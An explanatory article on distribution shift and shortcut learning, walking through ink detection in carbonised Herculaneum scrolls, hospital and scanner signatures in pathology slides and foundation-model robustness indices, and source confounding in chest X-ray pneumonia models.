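Ink on a fragment's surface has papyrus on one side and air on the other, while ink inside a scroll has papyrus on both sides, and the fibres blur it. The X-ray beam also has to cross much more material to reach the ink inside a scroll. The Vesuvius Challenge's *Multiple scrolls now show Greek letters* therefore ranks three tasks by expected difficulty: exposed surfaces, hidden layers within a fragment, and closed scrolls.

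The early scans also differed in resolution. According to the Vesuvius Challenge's *FAQ*, researchers scanned the first fragments at 3.24 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) per voxel, the smallest cube in a scan, and the first scrolls at 7.91 µm. A sheet of papyrus is about 100 µm thick, so it spans about 31 voxels in a fragment scan but only 13 in a scroll scan, and each scroll voxel averages over nearly 15 times the volume. Scrolls also differ in ink recipe and state of preservation, so their ink would look different even if they were scanned in the same way.

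If *x* is a small block of a scan, the difficulty is that

P_fragment(*x* | ink) ≠ P_scroll(*x* | ink).

The label means the same thing for fragments and scrolls, but the inputs that go with it differ. Held-out fragment data measure only how well a model handles fragments.

### From a fragment contest to a scroll

In March 2023 the computer scientist Brent Seales and the entrepreneurs Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross launched the Vesuvius Challenge, a series of prizes for reading the scrolls. In one of its contests, on the data-science site Kaggle, 1,249 teams competed to improve ink detection in fragments, according to Albumentations' *Vesuvius Challenge*.

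After ten winning teams published their models, the Vesuvius Challenge's *$12,000 Ink Detection Followup Prize (28 Aug)* announced further prizes for getting such models to work on scrolls. The organisers' simplest suggestion was to run a winning model on the main scroll unchanged ("Maybe it just works??"). They also suggested measuring how the fragment and scroll data differed apart from voxel size, so they already suspected that resolution was not the whole problem.

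A separate prize was offered for the first ten letters found within 4 cm² of a closed scroll. The two contestants who won it did more than run a model trained on fragments. The Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) describes their method, which began with someone looking at the scans by eye.

Casey Handmer, a startup founder, spent hours examining flattened pieces of a scroll now usually called PHerc. Paris. 4. In early August 2023 he noticed patches with a texture like cracked mud, and one seemed to form part of a letter. This "crackle" was the first direct evidence of ink inside an unopened scroll. It also provided labels in the same physical state, and from the same scan, as the data the model had to read, which no fragment could do.

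Luke Farritor, a college student, trained a network on the crackle. He found and labelled a few dozen strokes and some complete letters, then used each improved model to find more. Eventually the network marked traces that he couldn't see himself, and these formed the word *porphyras*, "purple".

Youssef Nader, a graduate student in Berlin, started from the Kaggle models instead and adapted them in four steps:

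1. He pretrained a network on unlabelled scroll data. A network can learn the usual textures of a scroll this way, though it doesn't learn which of them are ink.
2. He fine-tuned it on the labelled fragments, which supplied that missing information. The model then showed some letters in the scroll, without any manual search for crackle.
3. He marked what looked like letter shapes in the output and trained on those marks as well, repeating the process over several pieces of the scroll. Labels that come from a model's own predictions are known as pseudo-labels.
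4. He removed the fragments from the training data. The final models learned only from the scroll.

Fragment labels therefore carried over to a closed scroll once the network had also been trained on scroll data, and by the end those labels were no longer needed.

The contestants did all this with the 7.91 µm scan, so its coarse voxels had preserved enough of the ink signal. Earlier attempts to find letters in this scroll had failed because they lacked a model suited to the signal's form. The coarse voxels may still have made the ink much harder to find for a model trained on finer ones.

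### When a model supplies its own labels

Pseudo-labelling can also entrench errors. Suppose a network mistakes a certain kind of crack in the papyrus for ink, and the person checking the output accepts it. The next network trains on that crack as a positive example and marks similar cracks more confidently. The picture becomes sharper with each round, but that is not evidence that the strokes are real. The person can add errors too, for example by painting in the faint middle of a letter after recognising its top and bottom.

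The Vesuvius Challenge's *Tutorial*, updated in September 2026, lists four safeguards. The network receives only patches smaller than a letter, people label only strokes that are clearly and repeatedly visible, some regions are excluded from training, and papyrologists review every reading.

The first safeguard protects strongly against invented letters. In the 2026 work, a patch was about 0.6 mm wide, while the letters in one scroll were 5 to 6 mm tall, so each patch contained too little of a letter for the network to complete a familiar shape. The network could still mistake a crack for ink. The held-out regions offer less protection than they seem to, because people label them in the same way as the training regions. If the labellers consistently mark the wrong cracks as ink, a model that makes the same mistake will score well in validation.

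The papyrologists reviewed Farritor's image independently and all marked the same 13 letters, with varying confidence. They agreed more strongly on Nader's image and began to suggest words on the lines above and below. A network that works on tiny patches and contains no information about Greek is unlikely to produce a rare Greek word by accident. But the reviewers read the network's output, not the ink itself, and trained readers can see letters in noise. The two discoveries were also not fully independent, because Nader had seen Farritor's early results and chose to search the same area.

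Farritor and Nader then joined Julian Schilliger, who had written software for tracing the sheets, and the three won the contest's $700,000 Grand Prize in February 2024. They had recovered 15 columns with more than 2,000 characters, according to Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls*. The Vesuvius Challenge reports that they compared three network architectures, several window sizes and different validation regions to guard against overfitting and invented letters. Agreement between architectures makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one network, but it can't reveal an error in the labels that all three shared.

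A better scan later provided a more independent check. Angelotti and colleagues rescanned PHerc. Paris. 4 with 2.4 µm voxels, and the ink was visible to the eye in slices of the scan, as bright deposits on the papyrus. They marked these deposits in three dimensions and projected them onto the flattened sheet, where the marks matched the text recovered in 2023. Networks did some of the marking, and one of them had trained on labels that people drew on flattened surfaces, so the marking wasn't wholly independent of the older method. The deposits are independent of it because they can be seen without a network, which makes it very unlikely that the text was an artifact of pseudo-labelling.

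### Finer scans, and letters without new labels

PHerc. 1667 seemed much less likely to be readable. People had tried to open it in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s, and had reduced it to a core 8 cm high and 2 cm across. Kolirin (2026) reports in *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered* that it had a readability score of zero after the last attempt. The Vesuvius Challenge team later studied 8 µm scans of it for almost two years without finding a letter.

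In early December 2025 the team took the scroll to the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and scanned it with 2.4 µm voxels. The Vesuvius Challenge's *Finally—letters in Scroll 4!* reports that the team aligned the new scan with the old one to reuse the sheets it had already traced, then ran a model trained on three fragments. Letters appeared at once, although nobody had labelled any ink in that scroll.

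This reverses the lesson of 2023, when the best model no longer used the fragment data. It also avoids the main worry about pseudo-labels, because training without any labels from a scroll can't reinforce a model's mistakes about that scroll. The team reused the traced sheets, so better tracing doesn't explain the letters.

It is harder to say why the finer scan worked. It contained more detail, but it was also closer to the training data. Angelotti and colleagues list voxels of 2.2 to 2.4 µm for the three fragments, all scanned on the same beamline as the scroll, so the new scan removed most of the difference in resolution between training and use. The model had also changed since 2023, and no one has published a comparison that separates these three effects.

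Some evidence does point to the extra detail. The team compared scans of the same area of another scroll, PHerc. 139, at 2 µm and 9 µm. The letter tau was plain in the finer scan, but only scattered spots of ink remained in the coarser one. The team also used a model trained on 2 µm scans to train one for 9 µm scans. The 9 µm model still produced letter shapes, but weaker ones. Coarse voxels thus remove part of the signal, and how much is left probably depends on the scroll. PHerc. Paris. 4 had crackle that was still visible at 7.91 µm, but nobody found anything comparable in PHerc. 1667.

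### Testing on a papyrus the model has not seen

A smaller experiment measured the effects of resolution and of changing papyrus separately. In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri* (March 2026), Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues mapped the surface height of 16 letters on three opened papyri with an optical instrument, measuring a point every 0.34 µm. They trained networks to find the ink from height alone. They scored the networks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the true ink divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

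When the networks had trained on other letters from the same papyri, the median Dice was 0.89. When the researchers held out a whole papyrus and trained on the other two, the mean fell to 0.69, and the result depended heavily on which papyrus they held out:

| Papyrus held out | Samples | Median Dice |
|---|---|---|
| PHerc. 250 | 5 | 0.817 |
| PHerc. 248 | 5 | 0.757 |
| PHerc. 500P2 | 4 | 0.475 |

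This is the gap between an internal and an external test using the same instrument. There are very few samples, and each network in the second test had slightly less training data, so the sizes of the drops are approximate. Still, the low score for PHerc. 500P2 shows that a model can fail on a new papyrus even when the scanner and resolution stay the same.

The researchers also blurred the height maps to imitate coarser scans. They gave the blurred maps either to the network trained on sharp ones or to networks retrained at the matching resolution.

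| Point spacing | Median Dice, trained on sharp maps | Median Dice, retrained at that spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 µm | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| 1.02 µm | 0.758 | 0.754 |
| 1.36 µm | 0.634 | 0.586 |
| 2.04 µm | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| 3.40 µm | 0.029 | 0.483 |

At 3.40 µm, the network trained on sharp maps found almost no ink, while the retrained one seems to have kept about half its score. Distribution shift may not explain the whole difference, because the retrained network's Dice score of 0.48 may mean very little. On an image that is 30% ink, marking every pixel as ink would score 0.46. The retrained networks also levelled off at nearly the same score from 2 µm upwards, as expected if little usable signal remained. At 1.36 µm and finer, where scores were clearly higher with or without retraining, retraining brought no advantage. In these data, lost detail probably did more damage than the mismatch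 between training and test.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to X-ray scans, which record the inside of the material as well as the shape of its surface. Contestants read PHerc. Paris. 4 from scans with voxels far coarser than any resolution that worked here.

In 2026, the Vesuvius Challenge's *We are cooking* reported on transfer between whole scrolls. An automated research agent almost doubled the Dice score on PHerc. 1667 while training only on PHerc. 139. But the agent kept the designs that scored well on PHerc. 1667, which made that scroll validation data, so a third scroll would be a fairer test of the winning design.

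### What the scrolls contained

After the first letters, Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues went back to pseudo-labels to make PHerc. 1667 properly readable, labelling three columns over five rounds. To test whether the extra labels helped, they trained five otherwise matched networks, one on the labels from each round, and ran them on a column that none had trained on. More text became visible with each larger set of labels. They judged this by eye because the column has no reference labels, but errors that grew from round to round would be unlikely to produce more Greek text.

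In June 2026 they published all the surviving text of the scroll, the first from Herculaneum that anyone has read from end to end without opening it. The flattened sheet covers 1,231 cm², of which about 860 cm² is preserved writing surface, and contains the lower parts of 22 columns. Tracing each of the scroll's 31 turns still took about 25 hours of manual work. Nine papyrologists produced the transcription. They accepted a reading only if the traced surface lay tightly on the papyrus, the letters stayed the same across repeated renderings or runs of the model, and other reviewers endorsed the reading or reached a consensus. They marked doubtful letters and left 33 cm² of ink traces undeciphered.

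The text is a work of ethics, probably Stoic, about impulse, practical wisdom and whether people can become morally perfect. It mentions Aristocreon, a nephew and pupil of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. The handwriting and this name suggest a date in the late third or early second century BC. In PHerc. 139 the team found the title of Book 8 of *On Gods*, by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. Scholars had identified only the first book under that title.

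Other scrolls remain difficult to read. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues name two main obstacles, which make each other worse: tightly compressed layers are hard to trace, and the ink signal is weak. A 1.1 µm scan of part of PHerc. 1667 made some illegible passages readable, but scanning whole scrolls at that resolution is not yet practical. As of September 2026, researchers had not recovered any letters from several scrolls.

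That autumn, competitors found writing in PHerc. 306B, one of the hard cases. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026), in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, announced a prize for Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill after reviewing 25 submissions, several of which showed writing in exactly the same area. Competitors are supposed to keep new text private until the organisers announce it, so this agreement is better evidence than the match between Farritor and Nader in 2023. The results are still not fully independent, because all the teams could start from the same published models and labels.

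## Tissue slides that carry the mark of the hospital, the scanner and age

A microscope slide of a tumour can cause both kinds of failure described so far. Its colours can reveal which hospital prepared it, giving a network a shortcut much like the drift in the gas recordings. Ageing and poor scanning can hide the tumour or change its appearance, just as ink looks different inside a closed scroll. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, increasingly work from scanned slides. Researchers train networks on these scans to find tumours, or to predict mutations that would otherwise take a laboratory test to detect.

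### From tissue to image file

After a biopsy or operation, technicians either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax. They cut very thin sections, lay them on glass and stain them. The H&E stain combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. The technicians then add a cover glass, and a scanner photographs the slide at high magnification.

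Each step in preparing and scanning a tissue slide leaves marks. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) explains that freezing and formalin cause different distortions, and that colours depend on how a laboratory mixes its stains and how long it applies them. Cutting can fold, ripple or tear a section. Dust and air bubbles get trapped under the cover glass. Scanners differ in calibration, magnification and file compression. Some pathologists also ink areas of interest on the glass, and the ink shows up in the scan unless someone cleans the slide first.

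Hospitals also treat different patients, so the tumours themselves can differ from one hospital to another.

### What storage does to slides and wax blocks

Shaker, Sardana and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis is adversely affected*, measured the effect of slide and tissue age on an algorithm that outlines tumours in images of bowel cancer. The algorithm was trained on 20 recent images. The original scans dated from 2012 to 2014 and were made within a month of collecting the tissue. Years later, the researchers rescanned the same glass slides, and also cut and stained new sections from the stored wax blocks.

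The tumour area was within 10% of the original measurement in only 18 of the 68 rescanned slides. The total tissue area was similar in 56 of them, so most of the change was in what the algorithm counted as tumour. It generally found less tumour as the slides aged.

The new sections agreed even less with the originals, and only 3 of 31 were within 10%. The algorithm usually found more tumour in them, although one passage in the paper reports less. Shaker and colleagues suggest that sections from old blocks take up too much of the pink stain. But a new section comes from a different depth in the block, where the tumour may be larger or smaller. In addition, 45% of the new sections had folds, wrinkles or ripples. The comparison therefore shows how much the measurements changed but can't establish which was right.

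Haghighat, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, studied an archive of prostate slides that a research project had scanned years after they were prepared. They noticed faded stain, loss of detail in the nuclei, dirt, bubbles and loose cover glasses. Pathologists judged 9% of 107 archive slides (about ten) too poor for diagnosis, compared with 2% of 91 recent slides (two). With so few poor slides, the size of the difference is uncertain.

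Researchers can't always avoid old slides. Prostate cancer often progresses slowly, so a model that predicts survival has to be trained on slides from patients whom doctors have followed for many years. In use, however, it receives new slides. If the developers discard the worst archive slides, the rest may also be cleaner than routine ones. Testing on held-out slides from the same archive would not reveal either difference.

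### Adding damage to good images

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) digitally damaged images of prostate slides in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*. Their model sorts small square patches of the slides into tumour, normal gland and other tissue, and had scored above 98% on slides from outside its training set. They prepared six datasets of 120,000 patches each, using only patches that the model had classified correctly, so any error afterwards was due to the added damage.

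The researchers blurred and stretched the patches, overlaid dust, threads, stray cells and greasy fingerprints, and varied the stain, brightness, contrast and compression. They left out tissue folds, which were too hard to simulate. Every change caused some errors. The slightest blur made the model miss 372 of 50,000 tumour patches, and the next level made it miss 2,476, or nearly 5%, although pathologists would still tolerate both. A thread across the patch lowered the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, from 1 to as low as 0.92. Compression did less harm, and the score stayed above 0.95 until compression was extreme.

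Heat maps of the areas that influenced the model suggest that spots and threads mostly hid the tumour's features, so these errors don't come from a shortcut. Stretching and unfamiliar stains instead changed which parts of the patch the model relied on.

A slide contains thousands of patches, so a model that misses 5% of the tumour patches may still find the tumour. It is more likely to miss the tumour when the slide contains little of it. Many of the tumour patches the model missed after blurring contained at most one cancerous gland, or cancer that looks much like normal tissue.

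One of the six datasets came from the model's training images, and it lost less accuracy than the others under every kind of damage. Developers who ran a stress test only on their training collection would therefore underestimate the loss. Three other datasets contained images of the same slides from different scanners. The patches still grouped by scanner after a standard correction that matches stain colours to a reference.

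### How a hospital's stain becomes a shortcut

When patients differ between hospitals, the stain can be correlated with the label. Suppose a cancer gets worse within three years in 80 of 100 patients at hospital A and in 20 of 100 at hospital B. A network that recognises only the two hospitals' stains can reach an AUC of 0.80 for predicting which patients will get worse, by giving every patient from A a high score and every patient from B a low one. Within a third hospital, the stain doesn't separate the patients who will get worse from the others, so the AUC falls to about 0.5.

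Howard and colleagues demonstrated this problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. For six cancers, they trained a network to identify the hospital that had sent each slide. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across the cancers. A network that received only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences that doctors normally record explain little of the first network's performance. Standardising the stain colours lowered the AUC, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and standardisation method.

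The hospitals' patients also differed in the characteristics that researchers want to predict. Of the hospitals that sent at least 20 breast-cancer slides, only two had a majority of patients whose disease got worse within three years. Tumour stage varied between hospitals in all six cancers.

Howard and colleagues measured how much this inflates test scores by training networks to predict 58 patient and tumour features under two kinds of cross-validation. The standard version divided the slides into three parts without regard to hospital. The stricter version kept all of a hospital's slides in the same part and used an optimisation method to keep the shares of positives as even as possible. AUC was 0.069 lower on average in the stricter version, and 0.291 lower in the worst case. Networks could predict 56 of the features under the standard version, but could no longer predict 20 of these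 under the stricter one.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in performance. Slides from a new hospital also differ in colour from the training slides, which can make a real signal harder for the network to detect.

A network's internal features can reveal which hospital a slide came from, even if the network wasn't trained to identify hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) tested how well the features of two networks could identify which of more than 140 hospitals a TCGA slide came from. Accuracy was 70% with a network trained on pictures of non-medical objects, and more than 86% with one of the same design trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA. Some of that increase may come from the cancer types themselves, because hospitals sent different mixes of cancers.

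### The robustness index

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large image encoder already trained on a huge collection of slides, mostly without labels. The encoder turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and patches it treats as similar get nearby embeddings. A small classifier then learns the task from these embeddings. If patches have nearby embeddings because they come from the same hospital, the classifier can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut.

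de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index to measure this. For each patch *i*, they find the *k* patches with the nearest embeddings. With *y* as the cancer type and *c* as the medical centre, the index is

*R*ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(*y*ⱼ = *y*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(*c*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ),

where *j* runs over the *k* neighbours of patch *i*, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The top counts neighbours with the same cancer, and the bottom counts neighbours from the same centre.

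Take a breast-cancer patch from hospital A, with *k* = 5:

| Neighbour | Cancer | Hospital | Same cancer | Same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
| 3 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
| 5 | Breast | B | Yes | No |

Three neighbours show the same cancer as this patch and four come from the same hospital, so this patch alone would give 3/4 = 0.75. The full index adds up each count over all patches before dividing.

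De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancers and five centres, with *k* = 50. On this dataset, chance matches are equally common for cancer and centre, so an encoder that ignored both would score about 1. A score of 1 therefore means only that cancer and centre matches are equally common, and should not count as a pass.

Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon 0.84. Phikon-v2 scored lower than its predecessor, at 0.74. A simple classifier identified the medical centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%. Even with Virchow2's embeddings, it identified the centre about 96% of the time.

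They also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. They used the two cancers that all five centres had contributed, so by chance 20% of the neighbours that misled the classifier would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did, so the hospital's mark was contributing to wrong answers about the cancer.

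### PathoROB and its blind spot

Neighbours that match in both cancer and hospital add equally to the top and bottom of the ratio, which pulls it towards 1. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues left them out of the index in PathoROB, a later benchmark. It counts the neighbours with the same class from another centre (SO) and those with another class from the same centre (OS), and defines the index as

SO / (SO + OS).

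In the example above, SO is 1 and OS is 2, so the index is 0.33. This version runs from 0 to 1 with a tie at 0.5, so its values aren't comparable with the 2025 ones.

PathoROB covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres across three datasets. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten encoders and found an average index of 0.72, ranging from 0.47 for Phikon-v2 to 0.89 for GenBio-PathFM. Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 on Camelyon, a dataset of lymph nodes with and without breast cancer, meaning that almost all the neighbours counted in the index matched the hospital but not the tissue.

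*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) points out another problem with leaving out neighbours that match in both respects. A patch with no SO or OS neighbours among its nearest *k* doesn't affect the score. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the encoder, so two encoders' scores could be based on largely different patches.

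Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from every patch until they have five neighbours of the same tissue from other hospitals and five of different tissue from the same hospital, then compare the average distances. Their ranking of 20 encoders on Camelyon has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the PathoROB index, so the older score still works for comparing models. But their measure also identifies weak cases that a good average can hide. With GenBio-PathFM, 9% of the Camelyon patches were at least as close to different tissue from their own hospital as to the same tissue from other hospitals. That was the lowest share for any encoder, and the highest was 99%.

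### Repairing the encoders

In 2026 two groups tried to make existing encoders less sensitive to stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses PLISM, a public image collection covering 46 tissue types. PLISM's creators stained neighbouring sections in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, so nearly the same spot of tissue appears under 91 conditions.

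During training, the encoder receives a patch from one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the matching spot among 900 patches from another. All 900 share the same stain and scanner, so recognising that combination doesn't help. The researchers keep the original encoder fixed and train small added parts, which have less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder.

The PathoROB index rose for all seven encoders the researchers treated. Phikon-v2 gained the most, from 0.470 to 0.836, and Virchow2 the least, from 0.861 to 0.909. They had used this index to choose which version of each encoder to keep, so the gains somewhat overstate the method's benefit. A better check is a set of 38 slide-classification tasks from CPTAC, a separate cancer collection that played no part in training or selection. Average AUC on these tasks rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

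However, calibration (how well a model's stated probabilities match actual frequencies) worsened on average for four of the seven encoders. Scores on TCGA-uniform, a classification dataset drawn from TCGA, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. The encoders may have lost shortcuts that had inflated the old scores, or they may have lost useful biological information. Comparing the old and new encoders using Howard and colleagues' method of keeping hospitals apart would help to distinguish these explanations.

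Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Their results for Phikon-v2 also suggest how much the scanner matters. Before fine-tuning, Camelyon patches from three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed one cluster, while patches from two hospitals with other scanners formed a separate cluster for each hospital. Afterward, patches from all five hospitals mixed together and grouped by whether they contained cancer, although none of these hospitals had supplied fine-tuning data.

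They report no overall trade-off between robustness and performance, although one encoder, H0-mini, did slightly worse on a group of patch-level tasks. As of September 2026, their preprint didn't describe the training method, so other groups couldn't repeat the work.

### When the confounder is part of the disease

Correcting for stain and scanner can't remove every confounder, because some are part of the tumour's biology. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined models that predict biomarkers, such as mutations that guide treatment, from tissue images. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, bowel, lung and womb cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*.

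Biomarkers often occur together. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair that affects how a tumour looks. A model trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore learn to recognise MSI instead.

Suppose 60% of tumours with a BRAF mutation have MSI, compared with 10% of tumours without the mutation. A model that detects MSI perfectly, and nothing else, then has an AUC of 0.75 for BRAF. But it gives the same score to every tumour with MSI, and the same score to every tumour without it, so its AUC within each group is 0.5. Testing within each group therefore reveals the model's dependence on MSI, which can't be seen from the overall AUC.

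When Dawood and colleagues tested models this way, accuracy fell substantially within groups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* reports that models predicting MSI also did worse within groups defined by related factors. For some biomarkers, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions from tumour grade alone. Grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks, is already part of a routine diagnosis.

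A lower score within a group doesn't prove that the model relies on the confounder. High-grade tumours look more like one another than tumours in general do, so even a model that detected the intended biomarker might distinguish them less accurately. The comparison with grade is easier to interpret because it shows how much the model adds to what the doctor already knows.

The link between BRAF and MSI exists in patients and is not an artifact of the laboratory, so Steinmann and colleagues would call it world-induced. Because the link also holds at other hospitals, a model that relies on it can pass an external test and still be wrong about patients who have one feature without the other. Such errors matter most if a hospital uses the model in place of a molecular test, which Dawood and colleagues advise against. They think current models can be used, with caution, for triage, which means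 deciding which patients need further tests or need them first.

### A lung-cancer model that kept its accuracy

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, a model for this kind of triage. EAGLE predicts mutations in the EGFR gene from H&E slides of lung adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer. Patients with these mutations need different drugs, so some hospitals run a rapid EGFR test before full gene sequencing, but the rapid test uses up tissue that the sequencing may need. With EAGLE, a hospital would skip the rapid test when the model's score is very low or very high, and run it for scores in between.

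The team trained EAGLE on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and tested it on other slides from there and from elsewhere:

| Test data | Slide images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, held out | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, on three scanners | 241 to 294 per scanner | 0.870 to 0.884 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
| Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |
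| Memorial Sloan Kettering, silent trial | 197 | 0.890 |

The overall external AUC was 0.870, slightly above the internal one. But more than half of the 1,484 external images are repeated scans of 294 Mount Sinai slides, so the average is a poor measure of performance at the European hospitals. The comparison also depends on the mix of cases. On the internal slides, EAGLE had an AUC of 0.90 for tumours in the lung and 0.75 for tumours that had spread elsewhere. The Gothenburg slides came from lung operations, so their AUC of 0.772 is probably best compared with the 0.90. That gap is uncertain because there were only 95 slides, but the model did not perform equally well at every hospital.

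In the silent trial, EAGLE analysed new lung tumours for four months in 2024, but doctors did not use its results for treatment. Its AUC was 0.890, close to the 0.90 for lung tumours in the internal test. The proposed workflow would have avoided 18% to 43% of the rapid tests, depending on the thresholds, while being at least as accurate as the rapid test alone. The similar AUCs are good evidence that performance held on slides made after the team finished the model, but this evidence comes from the hospital that supplied the training data.

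For 224 slides scanned on all three machines, the correlations between EAGLE's scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. AUC barely changed, but switching scanners can still move a patient's score across a cut-off. The workflow is sensitive to this because its cut-offs are extreme, with the lower one between 0.004 and 0.038 and the upper one between 0.995 and 0.999. The team set and tested these cut-offs only at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so another hospital would need to check them on its own slides.

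Several things may explain why EAGLE did better at other hospitals than many of the models trained on TCGA, though no one has tested them separately. All its training slides came from one hospital, so the hospital's overall stain couldn't help predict the label. Colours and scanners still varied within that hospital, but this variation was less likely to correlate with EGFR status than differences between hospitals with different patients were. The team also used routine slides without selecting the cleanest, and took every label from the same sequencing test, run on the tissue block the slide came from.

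The encoder doesn't seem to be the explanation. EAGLE started from Prov-GigaPath, which had a PathoROB index of only 0.62 in Filiot and colleagues' tests, the third lowest of their ten encoders. The team fine-tuned it for the EGFR task on slides from a single hospital, so features that distinguish hospitals would have been little help. A low index is therefore a warning about an encoder, but it doesn't show how a model built on that encoder will perform.

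Slide artifacts still affect EAGLE's performance. Its AUC on TCGA rose from 0.860 to 0.918 when the team removed the slides whose artifacts hid the most tissue. In the silent trial, its false positives often had mutations in other genes with similar effects, such as ERBB2, so EAGLE may partly recognise an appearance that these tumours share with EGFR-mutant ones. The proposed workflow should catch these false positives, because it requires sequencing to confirm a positive result before the patient starts an EGFR drug.

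## Chest X-rays whose source gave away the diagnosis

A hospital's stain could hint at a tissue slide's label because hospitals treated somewhat different patients. Researchers have often combined chest X-ray collections that differ much more. In some COVID-19 datasets, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, so a network could get every diagnosis right just by recognising the source.

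### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to move. The software that labelled these images from radiologists' reports also counted a case as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

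The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested all three on new patients. The table shows the networks' AUCs.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

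Each network trained on one hospital's X-rays did worse on the other hospital's. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the Indiana AUCs are uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately. Differences in prevalence can explain this. Suppose a rule ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. If *p* is the share of positives that come from Mount Sinai and *q* is the share of negatives that do, the rule's AUC is

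½ + (*p* − *q*)/2.

In these collections, *p* is about 0.915 and *q* is about 0.201, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

The same shares nearly reproduce the network's AUC of 0.931. In 73% of random pairs of a positive and a negative image, the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. A network that always scores Mount Sinai images above NIH images ranks all of these pairs correctly. Another 18% of pairs lie within Mount Sinai and 7% within NIH, where the network's AUCs were 0.805 and 0.733. Weighting these AUCs by their shares and adding the 73% gives 0.93, even if the network gets all the remaining pairs wrong. Some of the 73% may reflect real illness, since Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. But within each hospital the network was about as good as the one trained there alone, so its high combined AUC is a poor measure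 of how well it detects pneumonia.

Training on data from both hospitals did no visible harm in Indiana, where this network had the highest AUC of the three. But its AUC of 0.931 overstated how well it would perform there.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

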